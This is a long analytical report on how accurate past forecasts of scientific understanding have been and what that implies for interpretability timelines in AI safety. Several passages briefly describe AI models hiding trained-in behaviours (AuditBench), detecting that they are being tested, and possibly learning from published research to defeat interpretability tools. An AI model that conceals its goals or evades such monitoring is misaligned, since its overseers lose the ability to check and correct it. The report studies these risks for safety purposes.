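Other researchers have not yet settled whether the result holds up. The Information calls the work controversial and reports that OpenAI has discussed an acquisition or partnership with Goodfire (*The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*). In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used. Explanations that work on familiar text might fail on gibberish, on patterns the model has never seen, or on prompts written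 to trick it into breaking its rules, and safety researchers most need explanations in these unusual cases. The post suggests testing whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour any better than just reading the prompt does.

### Does a changed aim count as a missed forecast?

Neither Google DeepMind's team nor Anthropic's appears to have published a date by which it expected to explain a language model completely, so neither missed a forecast by changing course. The same is true of OpenWorm, and Gao and Cammarata don't give dates either.

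A forecast that names a result and a date still counts if the forecaster abandons the work. Dalrymple's worm forecasts therefore count as failures, although he gave up the project. OpenAI's Superalignment goal likewise stays open until July 2027, even though the team no longer exists, because somebody else could still achieve it.

A change of aim suggests that the original goal was further away than its supporters had hoped. The evidence is stronger for Google DeepMind, whose team had been disappointed by its main tool, than for Anthropic, which had urgent problems to address. The Human Brain Project's move from simulation to databases was a similar sign, years before Markram's deadline.

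Anthropic's new priorities may also make its 2027 goal easier to reach, since that goal requires only detection. Its researchers could reach it with tools that reveal a problem without explaining the mechanism behind it. In that case, the judge should mark the 2027 forecast correct but leave the question of mechanistic understanding open.

### Score sheet

The table shows the status of each forecast as of December 2026.

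| Who and when | What they predicted | Date named | Confidence | Outcome | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Solving the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment | July 2027 | Not stated | Not yet due; OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024 | None yet |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Users will be able to know the true reasons for AI systems' choices | 2028 | 20% of respondents gave better than even odds | Not yet due; looks unlikely | None yet |
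| Casper, 2024 | Ten things Anthropic's next paper might include | The paper's release, 16 days later | 5% to 99% | Three happened, all of which he thought likely; average Brier score 0.02 | None, since the forecasts were about one paper's contents |
| Manifold traders | At least eight of the ten will happen | May 2025 | 16% at one point | Did not happen; Brier score 0.03 | None, since they thought it unlikely |
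| Amodei, 2025 | Interpretability can reliably detect most model problems | 2027 | A company goal | Not yet due; possible on a lenient reading | None yet |
| Amodei, 2025 | A reliable "MRI for AI" | 2030–2035 | "Bet strongly" | Not yet due | None yet |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Interpretability will add meaningful signal to safety assessments | October 2026 | "Moderate confidence" | Apparently met, by Anthropic's own account | At most 1 |

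## The scores taken together

Thirteen of the dated forecasts of understanding in the score sheets have come due. Either three or nine of them came true at least in part, depending on what counts as understanding.

The table includes forecasts that named a date by which scientists would explain a system, have its parts or a working copy of it, or understand it in some other way. It leaves out the Parkfield earthquake forecast, which predicted an event, and forecasts about medicine, things to build, AI alignment and the contents of a single paper. It also leaves out forecasts that something would not happen. Dalrymple's two dates for the worm count as one forecast.

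The strict judge requires everything the forecast named, and reads words like "explain" and "clarify" as requiring a mechanism. The lenient judge allows gaps, accepts weaker kinds of understanding and keeps the grades the Japanese panels gave.

| Forecast | Date named | Strict | Lenient | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958: psychological theories as programs | 1968 | Miss | Partial | At least 6.8 |
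| Brenner, 1963: the classical problems of molecular biology | 1973 | Partial | Hit | 0.3 for the genetic code |
| Human Genome Project, 1990: the sequence | 2005 | Partial | Hit | 0.87 (13 years against 15), or 2.1 with no gaps |
| Japanese experts, 1992: how cells turn cancerous | 2010 | Miss | Partial | At least 1.9, or at most 0.9 if partial counts |
| The same: the mechanism of ageing | 2013 | Miss | Partial | At least 1.6, or at most 0.8 |
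| The same: the neural basis of emotion | 2017 | Miss | Partial | At least 1.4, or at most 0.7 |
| The same: thought and neurons | 2018 | Miss | Partial | At least 1.3, or at most 0.7 |
| The same: individual ageing, with a therapy | 2018 | Miss | Partial | At least 1.3, or at most 0.7 |
| Crick, 1996: neural correlates of consciousness | 2000 | Miss | Miss | At least 7.5 |
| Koch, 1998: the same, in a small set of neurons | 2023 | Miss | Miss | At least 1.1 |
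| Markram, 2009: a simulated human brain | 2019 | Miss | Miss | At least 1.7 |
| Dalrymple, 2011: a simulated worm nervous system | 2014 | Miss | Miss | At least 5 |
| Anthropic, 2026: interpretability adds to safety assessments | October 2026 | Partial | Hit | At most 1 |
| Amodei, 2025: interpretability detects most model problems | 2027 | Not yet due | Not yet due | None yet |
| Wolpert, 2009: an organism predicted from its genome | 2029 | Not yet due | Not yet due | None yet |
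| Amodei, 2025: an "MRI for AI" | 2030–2035 | Not yet due | Not yet due | None yet |
| Koch, 2023: neural correlates of consciousness | 2048 | Not yet due | Not yet due | None yet |
| Median neuroscientist, 2024: emulations of a worm, a mouse and a human (three forecasts) | 2045, 2065, 2125 | Not yet due | Not yet due | None yet |

The totals are:

| Reading | Hits | Partial hits | Misses | Not yet due |
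|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| Lenient | 3 | 6 | 4 | 7 |

One judge counts 23% of the forecasts as having come true at least in part and the other counts 69%, although both are looking at the same discoveries. Nearly all of the difference comes from the five Japanese topics. Without them, the judges count three in eight and four in eight, because forecasters like Markram and Dalrymple made fairly concrete predictions that left less room for interpretation.

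Someone who answered "not by then" to all 13 forecasts would have been right on ten of them according to the strict judge, but on only four according to the lenient judge.

### Keeping the open cases in

On the strict reading, only three of the 13 results have arrived, even counting partial hits. Their delay ratios are 0.3 for the genetic code, at most 1 for Anthropic's goal and 2.1 for the genome without gaps. The average of 1.1, which is close to on time, leaves out the ten worst forecasts, whose results still haven't arrived and are getting later every year.

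Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends and some of the patients are still alive. They solve it with a survival curve, which keeps each patient in the calculation for as long as anyone followed them. For forecasts, the curve shows what share of results is still missing at each delay ratio *r*:

*S*(*r*) = Π(1 − *dᵢ*/*nᵢ*)

The product runs over every ratio up to *r* at which a result arrived. *dᵢ* is the number of results that arrived at that ratio, and *nᵢ* is the number of forecasts still under observation just before it. An open case counts in *nᵢ* until the curve passes its current ratio, then drops out without counting as a success or failure.

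For the strict reading, the calculation goes like this:

1. At 0.3 the genetic code arrives, with all 13 forecasts under observation. The share still missing is 12/13, or 92%.
2. At 1 Anthropic's goal arrives, with 12 under observation. The share falls to 92% × 11/12, or 85%.
3. Between 1.1 and 1.9, seven open cases drop out.
4. At 2.1 the complete genome arrives. Only four forecasts are left by then, so the share falls to 85% × 3/4, or 63%.

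About 63% of the results are still missing after more than twice the forecast time. Including the seven forecasts not yet due raises this to 64%. The typical delay ratio must be above 2.1, but the data can't show how far above. On the lenient reading, only 31% are missing at the forecast date, and the typical result comes early.

The end of the strict curve is unreliable because it depends on four forecasts with horizons of 3 to 15 years, and people who promise an explanation within three or four years may be unusually rash. The curve also doesn't show whether a missing result is late or will never come. For example, Koch's small set of special neurons may not exist.

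### Which forecasts people remember

Markram's forecast is famous because it failed publicly, while nobody collects the forecasts of obscure scientists who turned out to be roughly right. Selection can also favour successes. Historians quote Brenner's letter partly because the research programme it proposed succeeded.

Seven forecasts in the table, those of Simon and Newell, Brenner, the Human Genome Project, Crick, Koch, Markram and Dalrymple, are there because somebody found them worth retelling. Even the lenient judge fails four of them. The Japanese surveys avoid this selection problem, since the experts' answers were on file before anyone knew the outcomes. In life science, the surveyed field closest to this report's subject, the panels judged that roughly a fifth of the 1992 topics due by the end of 2009 had not come true even in part.

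Famous cases therefore probably exaggerate how often forecasts of understanding fail completely. Complete success does seem to be as rare as they suggest, since the panels graded only 7% of the life science topics as fully realized. But the two groups had different judges, so some of the gap in failure rates may come from the grading. Koch had to satisfy Chalmers, whereas a Japanese topic could earn the middle grade just by being vague.

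The five Japanese topics in the table are themselves a favourable selection, because their grades come from lists of early arrivals. NISTEP's summary of the 1992 survey also includes a topic on explaining human memory, recognition and learning, but that topic is on neither list.

### How well people forecast technology

The largest test of long-range forecasts is Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, which took forecasts made for ten or more years ahead from 16 old reports. A forecast counted as a hit if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time horizon before or after the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. Of the 435 forecasts that the study could check, 152 (35%) were hits. Among technology forecasts, 47 of 128 (37%) were hits.

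Forecasts based on expert judgement were the least accurate among the methods with a reasonable sample, with ten hits in 61 (16%). Almost all of these came from Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study. Mullins concludes that every method beats an uninformed guess, which would be right 21% of the time. That conclusion is wrong for expert judgement, because the statistical test merely failed to disprove its starting assumption that experts were at least as good as a guess.

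The same study shows how leaving out open cases can distort the results. It reports that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late, but it could measure timing only for the 236 of 423 forecasts whose events had happened. Among the expert forecasts, 19 of 58 had come true, on average about six years earlier than predicted. That average makes the experts look too pessimistic because it leaves out the two-thirds of their forecasts that had not come true.

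Military forecasts look much better. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 predictions for 2020 from five publications of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists graded them, with partial credit, and the average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communication and computing averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles 0.65. The rules were generous, since Kott and Perconti left out vague predictions and counted a technology however early it had arrived, as long as it existed somewhere in the world. But they also removed the forecasters' caveats, which could have lowered the score.

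Other checks fall between these two:

- Albright (2002) looked at forecasts made in 1967 for 2000 and judged about 80% correct in computing and communication, but less than half in every other field.
- Lyons, Chait and Valdes (2009), in *Forecasting Science and Technology for the Department of Defense*, report that about a quarter of one set of US Army predictions were on target after 15 years.
- Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. Their success rate fell from almost 40% for horizons of up to ten years to 14% for longer ones, whereas Mullins found about a third at every horizon.

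Scores for technology forecasts also depend on who judges them. In Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), one group of volunteers rated 42% of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 172 predictions for 2009 as true or weakly true, and another group rated 30% that way. Kurzweil himself counted 102 out of 108 as correct.

Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the Mullins study, doubts that anyone can learn much from such exercises. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (2019), he points out that old forecasts are often vague and seldom include a probability, that nobody knows how difficult they were, and that the forecasters had little reason to expect anyone to check them. He also warns against drawing major conclusions from the Mullins study. Most of these complaints also apply to forecasts of understanding. Of the 13 in the table that have come due, only Dalrymple's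 included a numerical probability.

#### Is understanding harder to forecast?

Forecasts of mechanistic understanding have probably been less accurate than technology forecasts, but the evidence is weak. Under the 30% rule, at most two of the 13 forecasts are hits: the genome sequence and Anthropic's goal. Brenner's would fail because biologists solved the genetic code earlier than the rule allows. Koch's can't be scored yet, because its window stays open until the end of 2030. That leaves at most two hits in 12, or 17%, which is less than half the 37% for technology. But if the true rate were 37%, a sample of 12 would still contain two hits or fewer about one time in eight.

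The Japanese surveys allow a fairer comparison because the same rules applied to every field. The panels judged the 1992 communications topics fully realized about five times as often as the life science topics. But most of the topics in both fields were technologies, so the difference may show only that living things are difficult to work with.

### Why the forecasts go wrong

The planning fallacy fits Dalrymple, who admitted to it at the time. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) cites research suggesting that managers estimate the length of projects quite well when they aren't directly involved. If the planning fallacy were the main cause, outsiders should do much better than insiders. Some did, such as the LessWrong reader who expected the worm project to fall short. But the Japanese respondents were mostly not predicting their own projects, and on the strict reading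 they were too optimistic about all five topics. The Human Genome Project's planners, who were predicting their own work, finished early.

Incentives may explain some of the overoptimistic forecasts, but probably not all of them. A scientist who wants money has reason to promise results soon. Lyons and colleagues note that committee members may promote their own subjects, and that the Army study lent credibility to budget proposals. But that study underestimated progress in computer memory and nanoscale manufacturing, even though it overestimated progress elsewhere. Koch stood to gain only a case of wine, and Dalrymple was answering a question on a forum.

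Armstrong and Sotala provide a better test. They examined 95 predictions of when AI would match human abilities, 62 by experts and 33 by others such as journalists and amateurs. Both groups favoured dates 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 34% of the experts' predictions and 39% of the non-experts'. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. This counts against the popular theory that experts choose a date about twenty years away because it is close enough to make their work seem relevant but too distant to embarrass them, since the non-experts had no research careers to protect. Incentives may well have encouraged Markram, but they don't seem to be the general cause.

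Hidden difficulty explains more of the record. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which takes a lot of work of a known kind, from "insight", which takes a new idea. Sequencing a genome was grind, and its planners could count the letters that remained, but nobody in 1992 knew how many steps it would take to explain thought in terms of neurons. People often discover what an explanation requires only after they know a system's parts, as neuroscientists did when the worm's wiring map failed to predict how its neurons respond to one another.

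The best evidence is that the same people did well on one kind of goal and badly on the other. The Human Genome Project delivered its sequence early, but the genetic diagnosis of common diseases that Collins expected by 2010 has still not arrived. The field, the funding and the person were much the same, so neither incentives nor an optimistic temperament can explain the difference.

Still, this explanation is easy to apply after the fact, because anyone can say a late goal was harder than it looked. Dalrymple knew from the start that the wiring map wasn't enough, and was confident anyway. In a proper test, independent judges would rate, before anyone knew the outcome, how much of the work toward each goal was routine.

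### Forecasts that were too pessimistic

Forecasters can miss shortcuts as well as hidden difficulties. Crick's doubts about working out every protein in *E. coli* are one example. The climate scientists interviewed in 2010 expected to learn less about climate sensitivity than they apparently have.

Forecasters who said "not yet" about brains and worms have been right so far, but one wrong number can make a careful forecast far too cautious. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI would reach human level by comparing the computing power it might need with the amount likely to be available. Cotra's estimate was the 2050s, which now looks about twenty years too late, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026). Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper, but assumed that better algorithms would make training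 about 30% more efficient each year. The actual figure was about 200%. When John Crox put newer figures into an updated version of the model, the date moved to 2030. Cotra wrote in the original report that algorithmic progress was the part she had spent the least time thinking about.

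## How far the record carries over to neural networks

Most forecasts of understanding have been about brains, cells and genomes, and their record could be a misleading guide to neural networks, which differ from these systems. Researchers can inspect every part of a network, which nobody can do with a brain, and AI systems now do part of the research. But networks also change faster than the systems biologists study, and nobody designed their individual parts.

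### The argument over the reference class

Park argues in *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) that biology is the best reference class for large neural networks, so the starting estimate should come from past attempts to explain brains and genomes. The argument rests on computational irreducibility, which means that nobody can work out a system's future state without going through every step that leads to it. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every step, but ecologists have no such shortcut for an invasive species. Park expects a powerful AI in a complicated environment to be irreducible too. Researchers would have to run it to learn how it behaves in a new setting, and studying its internals would rarely be a substitute.

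In the comments below the essay, Park gives an example from evolution. Natural selection favoured animals that left many descendants, but it gave them a drive for sex, which contraception separates from reproduction. Biologists worked this out almost entirely from behaviour. They still know little about which genes produce the drive, so a researcher who hopes to read an AI's real goals from its weights is attempting something geneticists can't yet do with a genome.

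Park also presents the Human Brain Project as a warning to Anthropic, which planned to explain large models circuit by circuit. The comparison is weaker than it looks. Markram promised a simulation of the brain, and anyone with enough data and computing power can simulate even an irreducible system by running every step, so irreducibility can't be why he failed. AI researchers also already have a working copy of the networks they study, which is what Markram wanted for the brain.

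Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, replied that interpretability doesn't need to predict everything an AI will do. Nobody can predict the chess program AlphaZero's moves without running it, but someone who knew that it searches ahead and prefers winning positions could predict that it would win. Researchers might similarly discover that a model checks whether it is being tested, change the result of that check, and see whether the model starts to misbehave. Jenner called this scenario unrealistically optimistic, but saw nothing in Park's argument to rule it out.

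Other commenters objected that the argument would also rule out predicting people, which we do fairly well from their goals and habits without simulating their brains. Park agreed, but said that finding those goals from inside the brain was the hard part. Another objection was that calling a system irreducible treats a matter of degree as a yes-or-no property. Chemists' models often work in unfamiliar conditions, while ecologists' often don't, and it is hard to know in advance which interpretability will resemble.

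Beren Millidge, who had worked in neuroscience, suspected that the Human Brain Project was simply badly managed and thought neural networks would be much easier to study than brains. But Millidge doubted that neuroscience was advancing fast enough for AI safety if powerful AI came soon, and Park agreed. By the end, they disagreed mainly about speed. The replies are convincing against the claim that interpretability can't work, but they don't show how long it will take.

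### What is easier and what is harder

Access is the biggest reason to expect shorter delays than in biology. Researchers can read every weight and activation exactly, copy the network as often as they like, and reversibly change any part. Randi and colleagues needed 113 engineered worms to test about two-thirds of the pairs of neurons in a worm's head. With an artificial network of that size, a student could test every pair in an afternoon and get the same results the next day. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford blog post, argues that networks should be comparatively easy to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built. "Designed" is too strong, though, because nobody chose the weights.

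We can't tell from this record how much difference access makes. Of the 13 forecasts of understanding that have come due, three were only for things AI researchers have from the start, namely a parts list (the genome sequence) or a working copy (promised by Markram and Dalrymple). The strict judge fails eight of the other ten, about the same proportion as before. But poor access may have caused many of those eight failures too, since nobody can record every neuron in a person who is thinking.

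Researchers can also study how a network forms, because they can save copies at any stage of training and its developers know what data it learned from. Biologists have no comparable record of how a brain evolved. Having this information should shorten delays somewhat, although outside researchers seldom get the training data for the leading commercial models.

Some design choices may make networks easier to interpret. Gao's team trained models whose weights were mostly zero, and Cammarata found that ordinary design changes had made one layer of an image network almost entirely interpretable. Park objects that a network simple enough to predict would probably be too simple to be very capable. Cammarata's result is some evidence against this, since engineers had adopted those changes for reasons other than interpretability. But the network was small, so for now the result justifies only a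 little more optimism.

However, neural networks change much faster than the organisms biologists study, so findings about them go out of date sooner. *C. elegans* still has the 302 neurons it had when Brenner chose it, and a fact about *E. coli* from 1961 is still useful. The model in which Anthropic found its Golden Gate Bridge feature in 2024 is long out of date. Methods often carry over to the next model, but researchers have to recheck each finding in a larger model. This is a bigger obstacle to a complete explanation than to a tool that detects one kind of problem.

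Interpretability researchers also lack a theory to guide their search. Biologists can assume that an organ which takes a lot of energy to build and has lasted for millions of years probably does something useful, and a gene's role in yeast is a clue to its role in humans. Meteorologists had the laws of motion. Training is a rough substitute for natural selection, because it tends to keep whatever reduces a network's errors, but nearly every part of a language model helps to predict text, so knowing this narrows the search very little. The lack of a theory is a reason to expect longer delays, though a weaker one than if experiments were expensive.

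Finally, an AI might behave differently because it knows about the research being done on it. Worms don't do this, and no forecaster in biology had to allow for it. Claude sometimes detects that it is being tested. Park worried that a future AI could learn from published research how to defeat the tools used on it, and wanted researchers to keep their plans off the internet and out of training data. By Park's account, many AI safety researchers opposed keeping such plans offline.

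### Two systems with nothing hidden

Two studies give a better idea of how much full access helps, because the researchers had all the data they could want and someone already knew the right answer.

One is Jonas and Kording's study of a games console's processor. Deleting transistors one by one, as the opening example showed, suggested a "*Donkey Kong* transistor" that doesn't exist. Their other methods were little better:

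- They compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as neuroscientists test whether a neuron responds to light. Some transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness, but none has the job of representing it.
- They averaged the activity of whole regions, as an electrode in a brain does, and found rhythms like those that neuroscientists report. On the chip, these were a by-product of transistors switching.
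- They recorded every transistor at once and used a standard statistical method to reduce the recordings to a few underlying patterns. Some patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal that controls reading from and writing to memory. Someone who didn't already know about those signals would have had trouble telling which patterns mattered.

Engineers can understand the same chip because they know how to group transistors into logic gates, and gates into adders and registers. The study's analysis lacked these concepts, and more data would not have supplied them. That is discouraging for interpretability, since nobody has an equivalent set of concepts for language models. But the study tested neuroscience's methods, and interpretability researchers have a better method. They can take an intermediate value from one run of a network and insert it into another run, as Anthropic did when it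 replaced "France" with "China". Swapping the contents of a register on the chip in this way would have let researchers identify its role fairly quickly.

The other system is a network trained on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder. With 113 as the divisor, 100 + 50 gives 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues explained how a one-layer network does this:

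1. It turns each number *n* into points on several circles, at angles of 2π*kn*/113, for five values of *k*.
2. It combines the points for *a* and *b* to get the angle for *a* + *b*, using identities from school trigonometry such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.
3. It gives each possible answer *c* a score proportional to Σ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), summed over the five values of *k*. The score is highest when *c* is the correct remainder. A wrong answer may score well on one circle, but it does badly on others.

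Interventions on the network supported the explanation. The network failed when Nanda and colleagues removed the five circles' contribution, and it did slightly better than the intact network when they removed everything else. In copies saved during training, the circles formed gradually, well before the network's answers to unfamiliar sums suddenly improved.

Later that year, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that a slightly different network can have the same circles and use them differently. It takes the midpoint of the points for *a* and *b* instead of adding their angles. The midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/113)|, so when the two points are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint carries very little information. The network's confidence therefore depends on the difference between the two numbers, which it wouldn't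 if the network added angles. Some networks use a mixture of methods. Anyone who saw the circles and assumed that Nanda's explanation applied would have been wrong about these networks.

Both explanations also described what the network's middle layer computed without fully explaining how. In 2024 Chun Hei Yip and colleagues showed that the layer's units together approximate an integral, much as adding up thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve.

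Full access helped. Other researchers could train the network themselves and test a rival account within months, whereas Koch and Chalmers waited 25 years for a test that settled very little. But access didn't stop researchers from wrongly generalizing from one network to similar ones, and they didn't explain a single layer of a network that does simple arithmetic until 2024. Mathematicians also already understood modular addition, so Nanda could recognise the trigonometry when it appeared, an advantage researchers won't have with a language model.

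### AI as the researcher

The strongest reason to discount the past record is that humans did all the work. The best evidence of how much AI now speeds up research is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

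The estimate is rough. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the benchmark analysis, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A twofold gain in results could imply a much larger gain in the speed of the researchers. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast of human-level AI was probably decades too late, now works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

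1. Models improve through more computing power and through better algorithms. If only the algorithms account for the doubling, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have become four to nine times as productive.
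3. After months of faster progress, the easy ideas are gone. The necessary gain is now perhaps tenfold.

Cotra calls the figure very uncertain. If it is right, and interpretability depends on labour and experiments in the same proportions, interpretability could go about three times as fast (√10). The speedup might be larger, because many interpretability experiments need far less computing power than training a new model. But METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers, and explaining a network often isn't such a task.

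#### Mathematics, with and without a proof checker

AI has sped up mathematics much more. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. An Anthropic employee proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November with the help of internal Claude models.

Software can check every step of a mathematical proof, so an AI can make thousands of attempts and discard the failures without taking up anyone's time. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes how OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and released 372 results in October. Of these, 42% came with a complete certificate from the proof checker Lean. Within four days, 3 of the 372 proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement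 means the same as the original problem, but that is much less work than checking a long proof.

Even in mathematics, where proofs have sped up, understanding may not have kept pace. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding." Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects many new uses for the ideas in the 372 papers "if and when" the relevant mathematicians understand them. Nobody has counted how many they understand so far. Aaronson adds that people could leave the understanding to AI too, but in AI safety that would mean trusting one AI's account of another.

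#### AI agents that study AI

Agents can already do some interpretability. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic gave an agent the same model, with a planted flaw, that human teams had investigated in the exercise Amodei cited. The agent found the root cause in 13% of attempts, or 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations. The agent that used natural language autoencoders in 2026 did better at this kind of task than agents with other tools.

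The results in *AuditBench* (2026) are less encouraging for methods that examine a model's internals. The benchmark contains 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours that it doesn't disclose when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools and did best with tools that examine only a model's outputs. Some interpretability tools that worked well on their own didn't help the agent much, so AI may get better at finding problems in models without getting better at explaining them.

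Researchers planted the problems in these experiments, so they had a known answer to check explanations against. A problem that arose by itself comes with no such answer, and a fluent explanation of it can be wrong. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that a tool may report that a model was reasoning about being evaluated when the activation contains no such reasoning.

### Can software check an explanation?

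Experiments can partly substitute for a proof checker when testing explanations of networks. An agent can predict the effect of changing a part, make the change and compare the result with its prediction. It can repeat this thousands of times overnight, which biologists cannot do with mice. But somebody has to choose the right changes. The two accounts of modular addition agree on almost every answer, and a researcher had to realise that the difference between the inputs would distinguish them.

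Jason Gross and colleagues came closer to a real checker in 2024. They took 151 very small networks trained to pick the largest of a few numbers, and used explanations of the networks to prove minimum levels of accuracy. Without an explanation, proving a network's accuracy would require running it on every possible input. A good explanation allows a much shorter proof, for instance by showing that the network treats many inputs alike. If the explanation is wrong or leaves too much out, the proof fails or guarantees very little. Gross and colleagues found that small irregularities, which their explanations ignored, added up and weakened the guarantees. That problem would presumably be far worse in a language model.

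Explanation will therefore probably speed up less than mathematics has, unless researchers find a way to use such proofs on large models. If judging explanations takes a fifth of the work and stays at human speed, the whole process can go at most five times as fast, however fast AI does the rest. If judging takes half the work, the limit is twice as fast. These figures are illustrative, but the share spent on judging is likely to grow as agents produce more explanations for people to judge. Narrow claims that an agent can test by changing part of a model should benefit most, and claims to have explained a whole model should benefit least.

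The same acceleration also gives interpretability researchers more to explain. If AI companies improve their models twice as fast, each explanation goes out of date sooner, and a team that works twice as fast may be no closer to understanding the newest model.

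## What the record implies for timelines and safety plans

The record of past forecasts is too small and disputed to pinpoint the year researchers will understand neural networks. Forecasters can still use it to make a starting estimate, then adjust for better access and faster research. Whether the estimated date is soon enough depends on when AI becomes dangerous and how much understanding a safety plan needs.

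### From the record to a forecast

Suppose a researcher thinks it will take five years to explain a leading language model. The numbers are illustrative, but the steps would be the same for any goal.

1. Turn the goal into a test. For example, a team publishes an explanation of the model that a person can apply without running the model. Sceptics then choose 1,000 changes to the model's internals, and the explanation has to predict the effects of at least 900 of them. Without the rule against running the model, a copy of the network would pass.
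2. Start from the reference class. If "explain" requires a mechanism, the typical delay ratio in the record is above 2.1. A ratio of 2.4 turns the researcher's five years into a median of 12.
3. Choose a spread. A result can come decades late but can't come more than five years early, so the distribution needs a long tail on one side. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. With a log standard deviation of 0.9, about two-thirds of the probability lies between 5 and 30 years.
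4. Adjust for the differences between networks and the older cases. If AI makes the research three times as fast, as Cotra's rough figures would allow, the median falls to 4 years.
5. Publish the probabilities, with dates, and agree on who will judge the test.

The chance of success within *t* years, for a median of *m* years, is

*P* = Φ(ln(*t*/*m*)/0.9)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations from its centre. For *t* = 3 and *m* = 12, *z* is −1.54 and the chance is about 6%.

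| Assumption | Median | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict goal, research at its old speed | 12 years | 0.3% | 6% | 57% |
| Strict goal, research three times as fast | 4 years | 6% | 37% | 92% |
| Lenient goal, research at its old speed | 3.2 years | 10% | 47% | 95% |

The first row gives the result a 17% chance of arriving within the five years the researcher expected. This fits the strict record fairly well, since about 15% of past results arrived by their forecast dates. The last row uses the lenient grades, under which 69% arrived on time. Lowering the standard therefore helps slightly more than tripling the speed of research does, which is a good reason to agree on what counts as success before arguing about when it will come.

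One missed date would be only weak evidence against the fast version of the strict forecast. Someone who starts with even odds between the fast and slow versions should still give the fast version a 40% chance after three years without success.

### When AI might become dangerous

A plan that relies on understanding works only if the understanding comes before the capability it is supposed to make safe. Both dates are uncertain, and forecasts of capability have recently changed a lot.

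The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, now expects very rapid progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI that a company would choose over the best team of human researchers working without AI, if it could have only one of the two. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

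Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. They attribute a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given a probability of under 4% for that much acceleration by November. If the 1.7-fold estimate is right, that forecast has a Brier score above 0.92. They then extended current trends in several ways and got dates for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. These methods share much of the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker support for those dates than it appears.

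The group's forecasts have moved in both directions. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its members, had a median of 2027 for artificial general intelligence until January 2025 and moved it to 2028 a month later, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that his median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in three months. The milestones differ, but a safety plan that depends on any one of these dates could need rewriting within a few months.

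Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. The two disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself by using a fixed supply of computing power more efficiently, for long enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to be confident that it can.

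In the table above, 14 years corresponds to Erdil's date of 2040, and one year to the AI Futures Project's date of 2027. If the capability arrives in one year, a plan that needs a full explanation is very unlikely to work, even if research moves three times as fast.

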